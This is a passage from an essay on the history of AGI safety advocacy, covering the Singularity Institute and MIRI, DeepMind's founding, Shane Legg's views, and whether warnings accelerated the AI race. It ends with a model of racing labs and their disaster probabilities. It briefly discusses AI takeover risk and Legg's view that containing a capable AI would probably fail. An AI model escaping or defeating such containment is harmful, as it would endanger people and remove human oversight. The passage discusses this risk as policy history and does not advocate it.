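The Institute was right that a small AGI company could matter. Most investors would have wrongly ignored DeepMind because of ten years of failed start-ups. The company's success is also evidence against the idea that small teams can never make progress without thousands of other people's inventions, since its founders chose a productive direction when few others would fund it.

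But DeepMind joined one of the world's richest companies rather than building an AGI by itself and overtaking the world. It used methods that university researchers had developed over decades, and it soon had rivals with similar methods. Hanson had expected useful ideas to spread like this. Hibbard's prediction that wealthy organisations would own the most powerful AIs also looks more accurate than Yudkowsky's fear of a hacker in a basement.

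Yudkowsky has conceded part of this. In a later conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that when he debated Hanson, few people thought of making real progress by using 10,000 specialised chips on a problem. He did not think this refuted his theory of self-improvement, because it was another way to get powerful abilities. Ngo thought the difference was mainly one of wording. But it matters for safety, because a company that has to buy 10,000 chips and train for months has time to notice problems, as does a government watching it, while neither would have that time if a program rewrote itself overnight.

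DeepMind also fits the Institute's definition of a careless project because it started without a worked-out design for safe goals, even though Legg took the danger more seriously than most AGI developers. Legg told Kruel that this was "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", since it is hard to make something safe before anyone knows how it will work. One reader replied that researchers could study a range of possible designs, verify that they were safe, and build only within that range. This would be a good policy for a group that knew which range to study. In 2011, though, the Institute would probably have chosen programs that rewrite their own source code, and much of its work would not have applied to trained networks.

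Legg's career is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's 2008 hope that anybody clever enough to build an AGI would see the danger in time. That hope depended on developers stopping once they understood the risk. Legg saw the danger before he founded DeepMind. He told Kruel that the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and that nobody had a good estimate. He still went on building, believing that somebody would build a powerful AGI whatever he did.

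Legg had still not solved the problem of goals when Patel interviewed him, more than twenty years after the Institute's guidelines. He thought attempts to contain a very capable AI would probably fail, so it had to be ethical from the start. He said it should imagine the results of each possible action, reason about them step by step and choose the most ethical action. Patel objected that people worry more about an AI caring about the wrong results than about it misunderstanding the results of its actions. Legg answered that it would need a deep understanding of ethics and that people would have to tell it which values to follow. Hibbard's 2003 proposal had also left this problem unsolved.

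### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Gregory argues in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that the people most worried about AI safety became the ones accelerating towards AGI. In 2025, Dai similarly charged that the Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI encouraged others to join the race. DeepMind is the main evidence for both claims. If the accounts of its origins are right, Yudkowsky got one founder interested in AGI and helped another meet his first important investor. StationLM says that Google's purchase of DeepMind then "radicalized" Elon Musk, who founded OpenAI as an alternative that would develop AGI safely.

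The Institute accelerated AI only if DeepMind needed its help and the field needed DeepMind. Some evidence suggests that DeepMind did need help. Hassabis told the interviewer Harry Stebbings, according to a transcript published by Versolexis, that in 2010 almost nobody was working in AI and everyone thought it was a dead end. This is an exaggeration, and founders often overstate how much others doubted them, but Mallaby also describes an idea that most people had dismissed, so another investor might have been hard to find.

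It is less clear that the field needed DeepMind. In 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's university laboratory won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. Neither DeepMind nor the Institute was responsible for that result, which would have drawn large companies to neural networks without them. The Institute probably did not cause the race. It may have brought the race forward, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

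In the December 2025 discussion of Dai's post, Steven Byrnes replied that Dai had combined the decision to try to build a Friendly AI with the separate decision to tell people loudly that superhuman AI was possible and dangerous. The Institute could have worked on an AI without giving talks or introducing people to investors, and Yudkowsky could have given the talks without planning to build anything. Byrnes pointed out that all the known ways the Institute helped DeepMind were through talks and introductions. He added that the talk in 2000 wasn't even a warning, since Yudkowsky didn't yet believe that AI was a serious risk.

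Byrnes would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat the Institute to AGI. He guesses that Hassabis expected the Institute to fail and saw it as a safety group whose work was irrelevant to building powerful AI. DeepMind's very different method supports this guess, since a company that feared a rival's seed AI would have had some reason to study seed AI.

This is a good defence of the plan to build, but the accusation then applies to the publicity instead. Byrnes accepted a strong initial case that the publicity had brought superhuman AI closer. It also helped create the field that studies how to make AI safe, and he had mixed feelings about the result. By default he favoured telling people when their lives were at risk. Dai could not easily object to that, since he had urged the Institute to do the same in 2004.

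The two decisions were also less separate in practice than Byrnes suggests. The Institute's 2011 plan listed the Summit as one way to attract people and money, which it wanted partly for Friendly AI research. If the Institute had not planned to build AI itself, it might have held a smaller conference, or one with fewer speakers who wanted to make AGI.

In 2011, Legg told Kruel that awareness of the risk was too low, but that raising it could be a "double edged sword". He thought that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Ambitious people who read that AI could be powerful enough to end the world may also conclude that it could be extremely valuable.

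### The race in late 2026

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are now among the leaders in AI development. Computing power is a large part of the competition between them. Mallaby says Google designs its own AI chips and can send updates to 2.5 billion users, advantages that start-ups renting other companies' computers cannot match. At a June event reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis said AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. He worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and called for regulation that could keep up with them.

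MIRI no longer plans to win this race. By 2017 it hoped that a careful team would build a limited AGI, just capable enough to end the period in which someone else's AGI could kill everyone. In 2018 it was looking for an alternative to the way developers train neural networks, one whose inner workings people could understand, and it kept most of its results private. By the end of 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic about this research. Since 2023 its main goal has been an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe. In 2000 Yudkowsky had told his supporters to fight or evade such restrictions. A halt is still very hard to achieve, but enforcing one is easier to imagine now that the leading projects need enormous data centres than when the feared rival was a programmer with one PC.

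The laboratories use an argument the Institute once used. Musk wanted OpenAI to be safer than Google, and Anthropic has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the front. This makes some sense, because if every cautious person stays out, the people who remain will be less cautious than average. But each new laboratory also adds a competitor. The two evenly matched teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model both settle on a safety level of 0.5, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If a third team joins and behaves as they do, the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. If the third team insists on total safety while the others stay at 0.5, it wins only about 4 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls only to 48 per cent.
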